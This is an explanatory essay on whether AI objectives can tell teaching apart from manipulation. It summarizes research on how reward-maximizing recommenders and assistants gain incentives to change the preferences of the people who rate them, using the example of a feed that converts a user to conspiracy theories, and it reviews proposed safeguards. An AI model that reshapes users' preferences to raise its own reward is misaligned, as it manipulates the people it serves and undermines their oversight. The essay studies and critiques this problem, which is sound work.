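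A study might give 500 people a new short story every day for six months, with half receiving only AI-written stories and half only human-written ones. A month after the last story, everyone would rate new stories of both kinds without knowing who wrote them. The difference between the groups' ratings would estimate the induced preference shift, which is how much people's preferences after dealing with a system differ from those they would have had without it. The researchers would also need to test whether either group had become better at noticing features such as an unreliable narrator. They might struggle to keep the human-only group from reading AI writing elsewhere, because people who read online already come across it and often can't recognize it.

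## Whether a reward function can separate teaching from manipulation

If a study like this found that a platform had changed its readers' taste, the platform's engineers would still have to decide whether the change was acceptable. Ideally, they would design the system's objective to reward teaching people and penalize manipulating them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and four colleagues compare eight objectives for systems that can change the people who score them, and find problems with all eight.

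### A model with a judge who can change

Engineers who use reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the number of points the system earns. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most points on average over a horizon of H steps. The reward function is fixed, so the model cannot represent a judge whose taste changes.

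Carroll and colleagues add the judge. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how the person rates what happens.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
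- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

Because T includes θ, the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. If a person scores a record higher after the change than before, the model doesn't specify which score should count.

A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so the model doesn't separate a change of rating or belief from a change of taste unless its user represents them separately. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but they note that existing methods for learning what people want mix the two.

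Influence, like the induced preference shift, is a difference from what would have happened without the system. The paper compares each policy π with a policy π₀ of doing nothing:

π influences the person if P(path of θ | π) ≠ P(path of θ | π₀)

The path of θ is the sequence of cognitive states that the person goes through. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person, even as a side effect. This definition covers piano teachers as well as cults, so it leaves open which influence is acceptable. It depends on what counts as doing nothing. In a clickbait example, the paper counts showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice it acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

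### The same numbers as a conspiracy feed and a music course

The paper's main example is about Bob, who uses a feed that can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then leaves him alone for a step, he goes back to his old self. An appendix gives the full set of ratings:

| | System does nothing | System acts |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | +10 | −100 |
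| Changed preferences | −100 | +100 |

Bob at first objects to conspiracy theories, even for times when he would enjoy them, but after he changes he wants them even for times when he would have stopped believing them.

Suppose we add up the points that Bob gives at each step, using whatever preferences he has at that step. The paper calls this real-time reward. The feed's first conspiracy theory scores −100, because the original Bob rates it, and each later one scores +100:

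two steps: −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 10 + 10 = 20 for doing nothing

three steps: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 for doing nothing

Leaving Bob alone scores higher over two steps, but converting him scores higher over three or more. Most people would call converting him manipulation, and would say that the later scores of +100 shouldn't count because the feed changed Bob into someone who would give them.

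Suppose the system is an app that teaches people to enjoy Bartók's string quartets. Ruth has enrolled because a friend loves them. Each evening the app can give her a lesson or leave her alone. With her present taste, she finds an evening of Bartók miserable (−100) and a quiet evening mildly pleasant (+10). After a lesson she loves the quartets (+100) and badly misses them on an evening without a lesson (−100), though her old taste returns if the app skips an evening. Nobody's taste changes this quickly, but the numbers and totals are the same as Bob's. This time many people would want the system to act. They would say Ruth's initial −100 reflected that she couldn't yet hear what was in the music.

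Carroll and colleagues use the example of an AI personal trainer to prompt the opposite intuition. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. The trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. They note that her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. They don't insist that the nudge is right, since it might be paternalistic, and they label it hard to assess. Their argument requires only that the right answer could differ between the two cases.

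The paper calls the situations of Bob, Ruth and Diana normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if it belongs to a cognitive state that some policy could bring about. Bob, for example, originally thinks the best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories, but after he changes, he thinks the best policy is always to show them to him.

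### What four objectives select

To train a system on such a case, an engineer has to choose whose ratings count. Over three steps, four of the paper's objectives give these totals for both Bob and Ruth:

| Objective | Whose preferences rate each step | Always act | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | 300 | 30 |
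| Initial reward | The person's at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | −300 | 30 |

Real-time and final reward favour converting Bob and teaching Ruth. Initial and natural-shift reward favour leaving both of them alone. Anyone who wants Ruth's course to go ahead and Bob's conspiracy feed to stop will think each objective gets one case right and the other wrong.

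The choice matters in practice because, according to the paper, engineers already make it without noticing. A recommender system that learns from clicks over many steps roughly maximizes real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles maximizing final reward, because people rate an answer after reading all of it. The paper acknowledges that this comparison stretches the idea of a preference change.

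Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people. Even with a horizon of one step, converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, because only the preferences Bob has at the end count.

Initial reward looks safer only when the initial preferences deserve protection. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training begins, the policy that maximizes this reward keeps showing him more, and would convert him again if he recovered. Natural-shift reward does slightly better here. Without the system, Bob would recover after one step, so the highest-scoring plan is to show him one more conspiracy theory and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. But if the system makes a new plan at every step, Bob still believes at the start of each plan, so the system never stops showing him conspiracy theories.

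Initial reward can also lead a system to change people in ways they later regret. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, and he would then dislike being one. Both initial and natural-shift reward favour encouraging him and continuing to encourage him, even though the later Derek gives each step −10.

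In another example, closer to acquiring a taste, a person and a robot share a kitchen in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. The person can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and doing either job makes them enjoy it more. Every soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so a person who loves handling onions has more opportunities for enjoyment. If the person starts out enjoying only deliveries, real-time reward gives the robot an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and comes to enjoy handling onions. Initial reward gives it an incentive to keep the person from ever putting an onion in a pot, since they might come to like it.

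An engineer could instead use only the ratings of one trusted self. This works for Bob if that is his original self and for Ruth if it is her later one. But somebody has to choose which self to trust in each case, and we had hoped to derive that choice from the objective.

### Long and short horizons

The switch at three steps isn't peculiar to Bob's numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about cases with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that nobody can undo. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. Suppose that, for some positive number ε:

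r̄(some policy after the change) − r̄(the best policy without the change) > ε

Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change the person.

This is because the system loses reward from the change once but gains reward from it at every later step. Bob's case doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because leaving him alone undoes the change, but the arithmetic is the same. Converting him loses the feed 110 points at the first step, since it scores −100 instead of +10. It then gains 90 points at each later step, by scoring 100 instead of 10, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss. A stronger objection from the original Bob would delay the net gain but not prevent it. If he rated the first conspiracy theory at −10,000, the feed would need 112 later steps to make up the loss, which would take less than four months at one step a day.

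A defender of real-time reward might reply that Bob's rating should take the future into account. If he would hate to be a conspiracy theorist for 20 years, he should rate the first step much lower than if the change lasted a week. The paper answers that the changed Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the original Bob could then lower his again, with no natural place to stop. Adding up the ratings also assumes, as Pettigrew's average does, that different selves use the same scale, which the paper also questions.

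Another example strengthens the second doubt. The original self gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it acts, while the changed self gives 25 and 20, so both selves would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout earns 15 points, while acting twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The changed self gives more points whatever the system does, so the system earns more by creating that self, against the wishes of both.

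With real-time reward, shortening the horizon protects Bob, but it also stops Ruth's lessons. A short horizon also fails whenever influence raises the reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, increases the reward today but leaves users disillusioned tomorrow, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it. A longer horizon would include the later loss in reward, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But it would also let the system discover slower forms of influence, such as making users addicted.

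A system can also have a longer horizon than it appears to. In 2016 YouTube chose recommendations one at a time by predicting how long the user would watch during the session. If a company repeatedly trains such a system on data from its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system gradually arrives at the policy that a planner considering the whole session would have chosen. On real platforms, changing users and videos weaken this effect, as does reordering recommendations for variety, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

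### Giving every self a veto

The paper's most cautious proposal avoids choosing between selves. It allows a system to influence someone only if every reachable self thinks that the system's policy is at least as good as doing nothing:

total_θ(π) ≥ total_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

Here total_θ is the average total rating when the self with cognitive state θ rates every step. The paper calls such a policy unambiguously desirable. From these policies, it selects one that nobody could improve for one self without making it worse for another. Each self compares only its own ratings, so a self that rates highly has no more influence than one that rates low.

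The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but the undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher would all rather have either career than stay undecided. The rule therefore allows an AI system to encourage either choice.

The rule allows only inaction for both Bob and Ruth. The original self loses 110 points whenever the system acts, so it vetoes any policy that includes even one conspiracy theory or one lesson. This is the right result for Bob, but it means Ruth never learns to enjoy Bartók. We got roughly the same result by requiring approval both before and after a change, which would have forbidden the boy's piano lessons.

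The veto is stricter than that, because possible selves who may never exist also hold it. Suppose a music service could introduce a listener to folk songs, a change she would welcome both before and after it. A different policy could turn her into a fanatic who wants only jazz. If the service did nothing, she would hear her own collection on shuffle, which includes some jazz, so the fanatic would veto any evening of folk that replaced it. The more ways a service has of changing people, the more of these possible selves it must satisfy, including ones it ought never to create.

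Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is often too conservative. They suggest that if inaction is the only policy everyone can accept, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for the conspiracy feed, but following it would also mean closing the music school.

### What the result rules out

Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if a case has one morally correct answer, we may not be able to find it from the case's mathematical structure. The examples of Bob and Ruth support this, because a rule that considers only the ratings, and how the system's actions change them, must treat the two alike. If they deserve different treatment, any such rule is wrong about at least one of them.

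The paper also imagines a system that might face either Bob's case or Diana's at random, and says that any objective would produce the wrong behaviour in at least one. This is true only if the objective doesn't distinguish between the cases. An engineer could write one that uses the original self's judgement about conspiracies and the later self's about exercise. The paper says that such tailored objectives are easy to write for simple examples. Its more convincing point is about social media, where a system may influence people's hobbies, holidays and politics, and nobody can write a separate rule for every case in advance.

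Another of the paper's own theorems shows that a reward function can express any way of scoring a complete record of what the system did and how the person changed. An engineer can build an ordinary MDP in which each state contains the whole record so far and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score. The best policies in this MDP are the ones that the original scoring rated highest. The reward function can therefore subtract 1,000 points if the record includes a cult drugging someone, but no formula can distinguish teaching from manipulation if the record includes only the fact that the system acted.

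The result therefore shows that an objective can't separate teaching from manipulation using the ratings alone, though one with more information might. In the story, Ruth enrolled in her course and Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, but neither fact appears in the table. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model and suggest letting people rate the change from one reward function to another as well as the system's actions.

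We can try this on the example. Let k be the number of points that the original self gives to the change itself. Over three steps, initial reward then becomes:

always act: −300 + k

never act: 30

If Ruth wants to come to love Bartók and gives that change 500 points, the lessons score 200 and the app should teach her. If Bob gives the change in himself −500 points, the conspiracy theories score −800 and the feed should not show them to him. The same objective now gives different results in the two cases because it includes higher-order preferences.

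This repair is incomplete. Over five evenings, the lessons would score 0 and doing nothing would score 50, because Ruth's old dislike of Bartók still counts against every lesson even after she has come to love his music. The engineer would have to use her new ratings once she had approved the change. Since people also care how their tastes form, the record would have to distinguish lessons from drugs, and people would have to rate the method as well as the change.

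Engineers would also need to ask people what they want to like in future, rather than whether they approve of their current tastes. Someone may be embarrassed by a love of quiz shows without wanting to lose it, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* separates such disapproval from a preference about future tastes. According to the paper, a recommender system can go wrong by changing people's tastes in ways they don't want or by trapping them in tastes they want to leave. The paper also argues that higher-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Seeing a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change that wish. If this is right, higher-order preferences are harder for a system to change than tastes are, but a system might still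 change them over years.

Scoring what a fully informed Ruth would want for herself, as in Railton's account, does not avoid these questions. Franklin and colleagues observe that requirements such as full information and time to reflect are themselves higher-order preferences. An engineer who scores Ruth's ideal preferences must first decide which conditions make them ideal.

Asking people can also change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive but not when told how many die, although the odds are the same. Ruth may give the change 500 points if the app asks whether she would like to "become a more sophisticated listener", but −500 if it asks whether she wants a program to alter her taste. An app that gains when she agrees has an incentive to choose the first wording.

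Some of the missing information can come from tests instead of from asking people what they want. An objective could reward Ruth's improvement on odd-one-out tests, for example. Flattery wouldn't improve her scores, but forced drilling would, so the objective would still need to include whether she had agreed to the lessons and could stop them.

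## Proposed limits on systems that influence taste

Researchers have proposed several limits on how far a system may change people's preferences. A useful limit on influencing taste should stop a system that works like the cult that drugged and coerced Elsa into loving jazz, but allow one that works like a good music teacher, such as the app that gives Ruth lessons on Bartók's quartets.

### Penalizing changes of taste

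Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggested predicting how a recommender system would change its users before releasing it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how their preferences develop.
2. They use the model to simulate how those users would change under a new recommender.
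3. They choose some "safe" preferences for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences people had at the start and those they would develop if the system picked items at random.
4. They train the new recommender to choose items that people would value by the safe preferences as well as by their current ones.

Write r(x, u) for how much a person with preferences u values item x. The system's score at time t is then:

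r(xₜ, uₜ) + ν₁ · r(xₜ, u₀) + ν₂ · r(xₜ, uₜ*)

Here uₜ is what the person prefers at time t, u₀ is what they preferred at the start, and uₜ* is what they would have preferred under random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe preferences count.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, in a setting designed to reward steering people. Without the penalty, a system that planned ahead scored 7.49 when judged by users' current preferences and −0.08 when judged by their initial ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 and 6.21. Engagement therefore fell by about 30 per cent, a loss the researchers call slight but few companies would accept willingly.

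The penalty stops Ruth's lessons. Take doing nothing as the baseline instead of random recommendations. Over three evenings, the lessons score 100 by the preferences she has at the time and −300 by each of the safe ones. With equal weights:

lessons every evening: 100 − 300 − 300 = −500

no lessons: 30 + 30 + 30 = 90

If the engineers reduce ν₁ and ν₂ to 0.1, the lessons win by 40 to 36. But Bob's conspiracy feed has the same numbers, so it wins too, and no choice of weights can separate them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes, and they don't want systems to keep people's preferences static. They also suggest using the method to flag changes for investigation. This suits taste better, because flagging both the lessons and the feed is still useful if someone then examines what each is doing.

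### Removing the reward for changing people

Designers could instead give a system no credit for what it gains by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for anything "delicate", meaning anything that is easy to harm deliberately and for which it is hard to say what we want. Its examples include political beliefs, and taste seems to qualify too.

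For each action the system might take, engineers estimate how the person's taste would have developed if the system had taken some default action. They then score the real action as if the person had that taste.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns 10 points and the long path earns 1, but somebody is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Under the new scoring, the robot gets no credit for a path it cleared by pushing someone, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path. Similarly, a music service would have no reason to make Finley love jazz, but it could play jazz if a friend had already led Finley to love it.

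This removes the cult's motive for converting Elsa, since her approval after conversion would no longer count. It also removes the teacher's motive, because the app would score each lesson as if the student still strongly disliked Bartók.

Removing a system's incentive to change preferences doesn't stop it from changing them, either. In a simulation where users grew more interested in whatever they saw, the new scoring slowed the drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might be robust enough because they already withstand pressure from many sides. Taste in paintings is probably less robust, since Cutting shifted his students' preferences with a few two-second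 showings.

### Asking permission first

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, who wrote *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both of these methods ignore whether people welcome the change in their preferences. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change a person's preferences and, before showing it, ask whether the person is comfortable with that. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it.

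This would allow Ruth's lessons and stop Elsa's conversion. But it needs an accurate forecast, and Finley's platform would have had to foresee an obsession after a handful of videos. Answering a question before every song would also be tiresome, when one song hardly changes anyone. A service could instead ask about the general direction, for example by telling Finley that people who watch this much jazz often end up watching it every evening.

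Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might change what people want to become before asking for their consent, and they don't know how easy this would be. A cult could do it by inviting recruits to friendly dinners for a month before mentioning the initiation. It would help to ask people at the start which methods they would refuse, and to hold the system to their answers.

### Kanwal and Tran's constraints

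In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose a system that pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. θₜ denotes all of a person's preferences at time t, and sₜ denotes their situation and beliefs.

**Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers, D_coh, added up over time:

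Σ γᵗ · D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

The factor γ, which is at most 1, can make later conflict count for less, and ε_coh is the most conflict allowed.

**Reflective endorsement** limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, τ, judged by their final preferences, θ_T:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

**Bounded influence** compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

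Δ(t) = distance between expected θₜ with the system and expected θₜ with the baseline

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

**Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences don't grow, on average, from one step to the next. **Empowerment under uncertainty** requires a system to keep more of the person's options open when its estimate of what they want is less certain. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this requirement.

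The endorsement constraint has the same flaw as any test that relies on approval afterwards, because the cult can satisfy it by changing the person who endorses. If ε_refl were strict enough, Elsa's conversion would pass, but Daniel's self-training in jazz would fail because he sometimes regrets the time it took.

Coherence has a similar weakness, because the constraint favours whoever ends the conflict fastest. Suppose Daniel is torn between boredom and curiosity for ten weeks, at 0.5 points of conflict a week, while Elsa has 1 point a week for two weeks and then none. With no discounting, his total is 5 and hers is 2.

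The empowerment constraint would help Elsa at the start, when nobody could be sure what she wanted. But it relaxes as the system becomes more certain of her preferences, and a devotee's preferences are very easy to predict. The rule about beliefs would forbid the cult to lie about jazz or about itself, but the cult could still use drugs if it told the truth.

The remaining proposal, bounded influence, doesn't depend on what Elsa thinks after her conversion. The cult changed her enormously compared with her ordinary life, so a modest limit would rule it out. The same limit would also rule out much of what a music teacher does, unless we choose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If Ruth's app changes her about as much as a tutor would, its influence counts as roughly zero. This baseline separates the app from the cult,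 but only because somebody has decided that Bartók is worth teaching and that conspiracy theories aren't. If the cult could choose its own leader as the baseline, its influence would count as roughly zero too.

The formulas for bounded influence also need work. Kanwal and Tran want δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could move someone the whole permitted distance in a single step. Limiting the increase in Δ between steps would be closer to their aim. The limit on the total is too strict, because a lasting change counts against it again at every step. If Ruth's love of Bartók lasts and keeps her 1 unit from the baseline, then with weekly steps and a budget B of 50, the app would break the limit within a year even if it never gave her another lesson.

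Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as a starting point and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure each distance and where to set each limit. They also acknowledge that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate where people's preferences already involve harm, as in addiction.

### Feeds that people can inspect and edit

Some researchers would rather give people more control than limit the system. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that recommenders work from poor evidence of what people want on reflection. If a video plays for twelve seconds, the viewer may have enjoyed it, hated it or stopped scrolling to talk to their spouse.

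Meta has built an editable feed on a large scale, on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which shows people a list of their inferred interests in plain words. They can add or remove interests, and their edits override whatever the system later infers from their behaviour. In a review, 393 users judged that about 88.5 per cent of the listed interests were accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 per cent reflected things they had watched without being interested in them, which supports Brown's complaint. Users who added interests received a matching video later the same day for an average of 79.6 per cent of them.

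People liked 11.55 per cent of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90 per cent of the others they saw. But they skipped the matching ones slightly more often and spent 10 per cent less time on each. These are the company's own figures, and the comparison wasn't randomized. Still, a platform that counts only viewing time would have a reason to ignore what people ask for. It might also mistake learners' skips for a lack of interest, since someone who has just decided to explore string quartets will probably skip many of them.

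Brown notes that many people don't bother with the controls they already have. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested whether prompts would help. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts prompts people to say, while they scroll, whether they want more or less of something. It then inserts and removes videos, and simulates watching and liking others in the background so that YouTube recommends more of them. Eight people used it over ten days, while seven used a version that made them open a separate page to change their preferences.

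People who received prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those in the other group. One person in that other group forgot the system existed. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49.3 per cent of feeds in the prompted group and 20.3 per cent in the other, and the prompted group felt more in control. One participant, whose feed was full of classic rock, asked for videos about electronic music production and began to see them.

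Barua and colleagues report that participants mostly asked for topics and seldom mentioned wider concerns such as variety or compulsive use. This is only suggestive, because the study had 15 participants, mostly young and recruited through personal connections. The prompts also directed their attention to whatever was on the screen.

An editable feed helps Ruth, who can ask for quartets. It would also have helped Finley, who might have noticed jazz climbing the list and decided whether to allow it. But it does little for Elsa after her conversion, because she would delete everything except jazz.

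Control can also keep people from finding anything new. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women, which she would probably never have asked for. Brown's remedy is for platforms to keep making such suggestions but explain them. He imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees conservative religious posts, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and withdraws from her family. If the platform had told her that it chose the posts because of her neighbourhood, she wouldn't have drawn that conclusion. Brown bases his argument on cases like these rather than a study of users. But his remedy makes sense for Finley, who could have learned why the jazz videos kept coming and would still have discovered jazz.

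### Separating the teacher from the examiner

Engineers could score a system with judges it hasn't influenced, much as schools often have someone other than the teacher mark the final examination. The system could still change its users, but making them easier to please wouldn't raise its score.

The way engineers keep the judges separate from the system matters. One proposal moves recommenders between groups of users so that none gains from changing its own users' preferences. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in their simulation, preferences drifted less at first but more in the end, because the recommendations became more accurate and users grew fonder of what they saw. Another proposal is to learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it and use it as the judge. Flattery can't change the frozen model, but the model will still predict that Ruth hates Bartók even if she comes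 to like his music.

Engineers could also wait before asking people to judge a system. The students who had explained their choice of poster were less satisfied with it three weeks later. A delay would also reveal when an app's lessons pleased people only while a charming presenter was talking. It wouldn't reveal the cult's influence, because that lasts. Waiting also slows development, since engineers who need three months for each score can improve the system only four times a year.

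The main drawback of using judges the system hasn't influenced is that they may be unable to recognize what the taught judges have learned. Suppose Ruth and her fellow pupils rate a Bartók quartet 8 out of 10, and people who have never studied such music rate it 3. The pupils may hear more in it, or the app may have conditioned them to like it. We can't tell which from the newcomers' rating, and a system that tried to please the newcomers would replace Bartók with something easier.

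People who learned to appreciate quartets from other teachers would make better examiners. If they also give the Bartók an 8, the app's pupils have probably found something in it. If the pupils also give an 8 to a dull quartet by the app's own composer, but the outsiders give it a 4, the app has probably taught its pupils to like whatever it plays. The outsiders could also set odd-one-out tests.

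Such examiners would notice that Elsa applauds every solo, good or bad, but they would still have to ask how each pupil had learned. They also won't always be available. A new kind of music has no listeners who learned it elsewhere, and if one platform came to give most of the world's music lessons, the old kinds would soon have few such listeners too.
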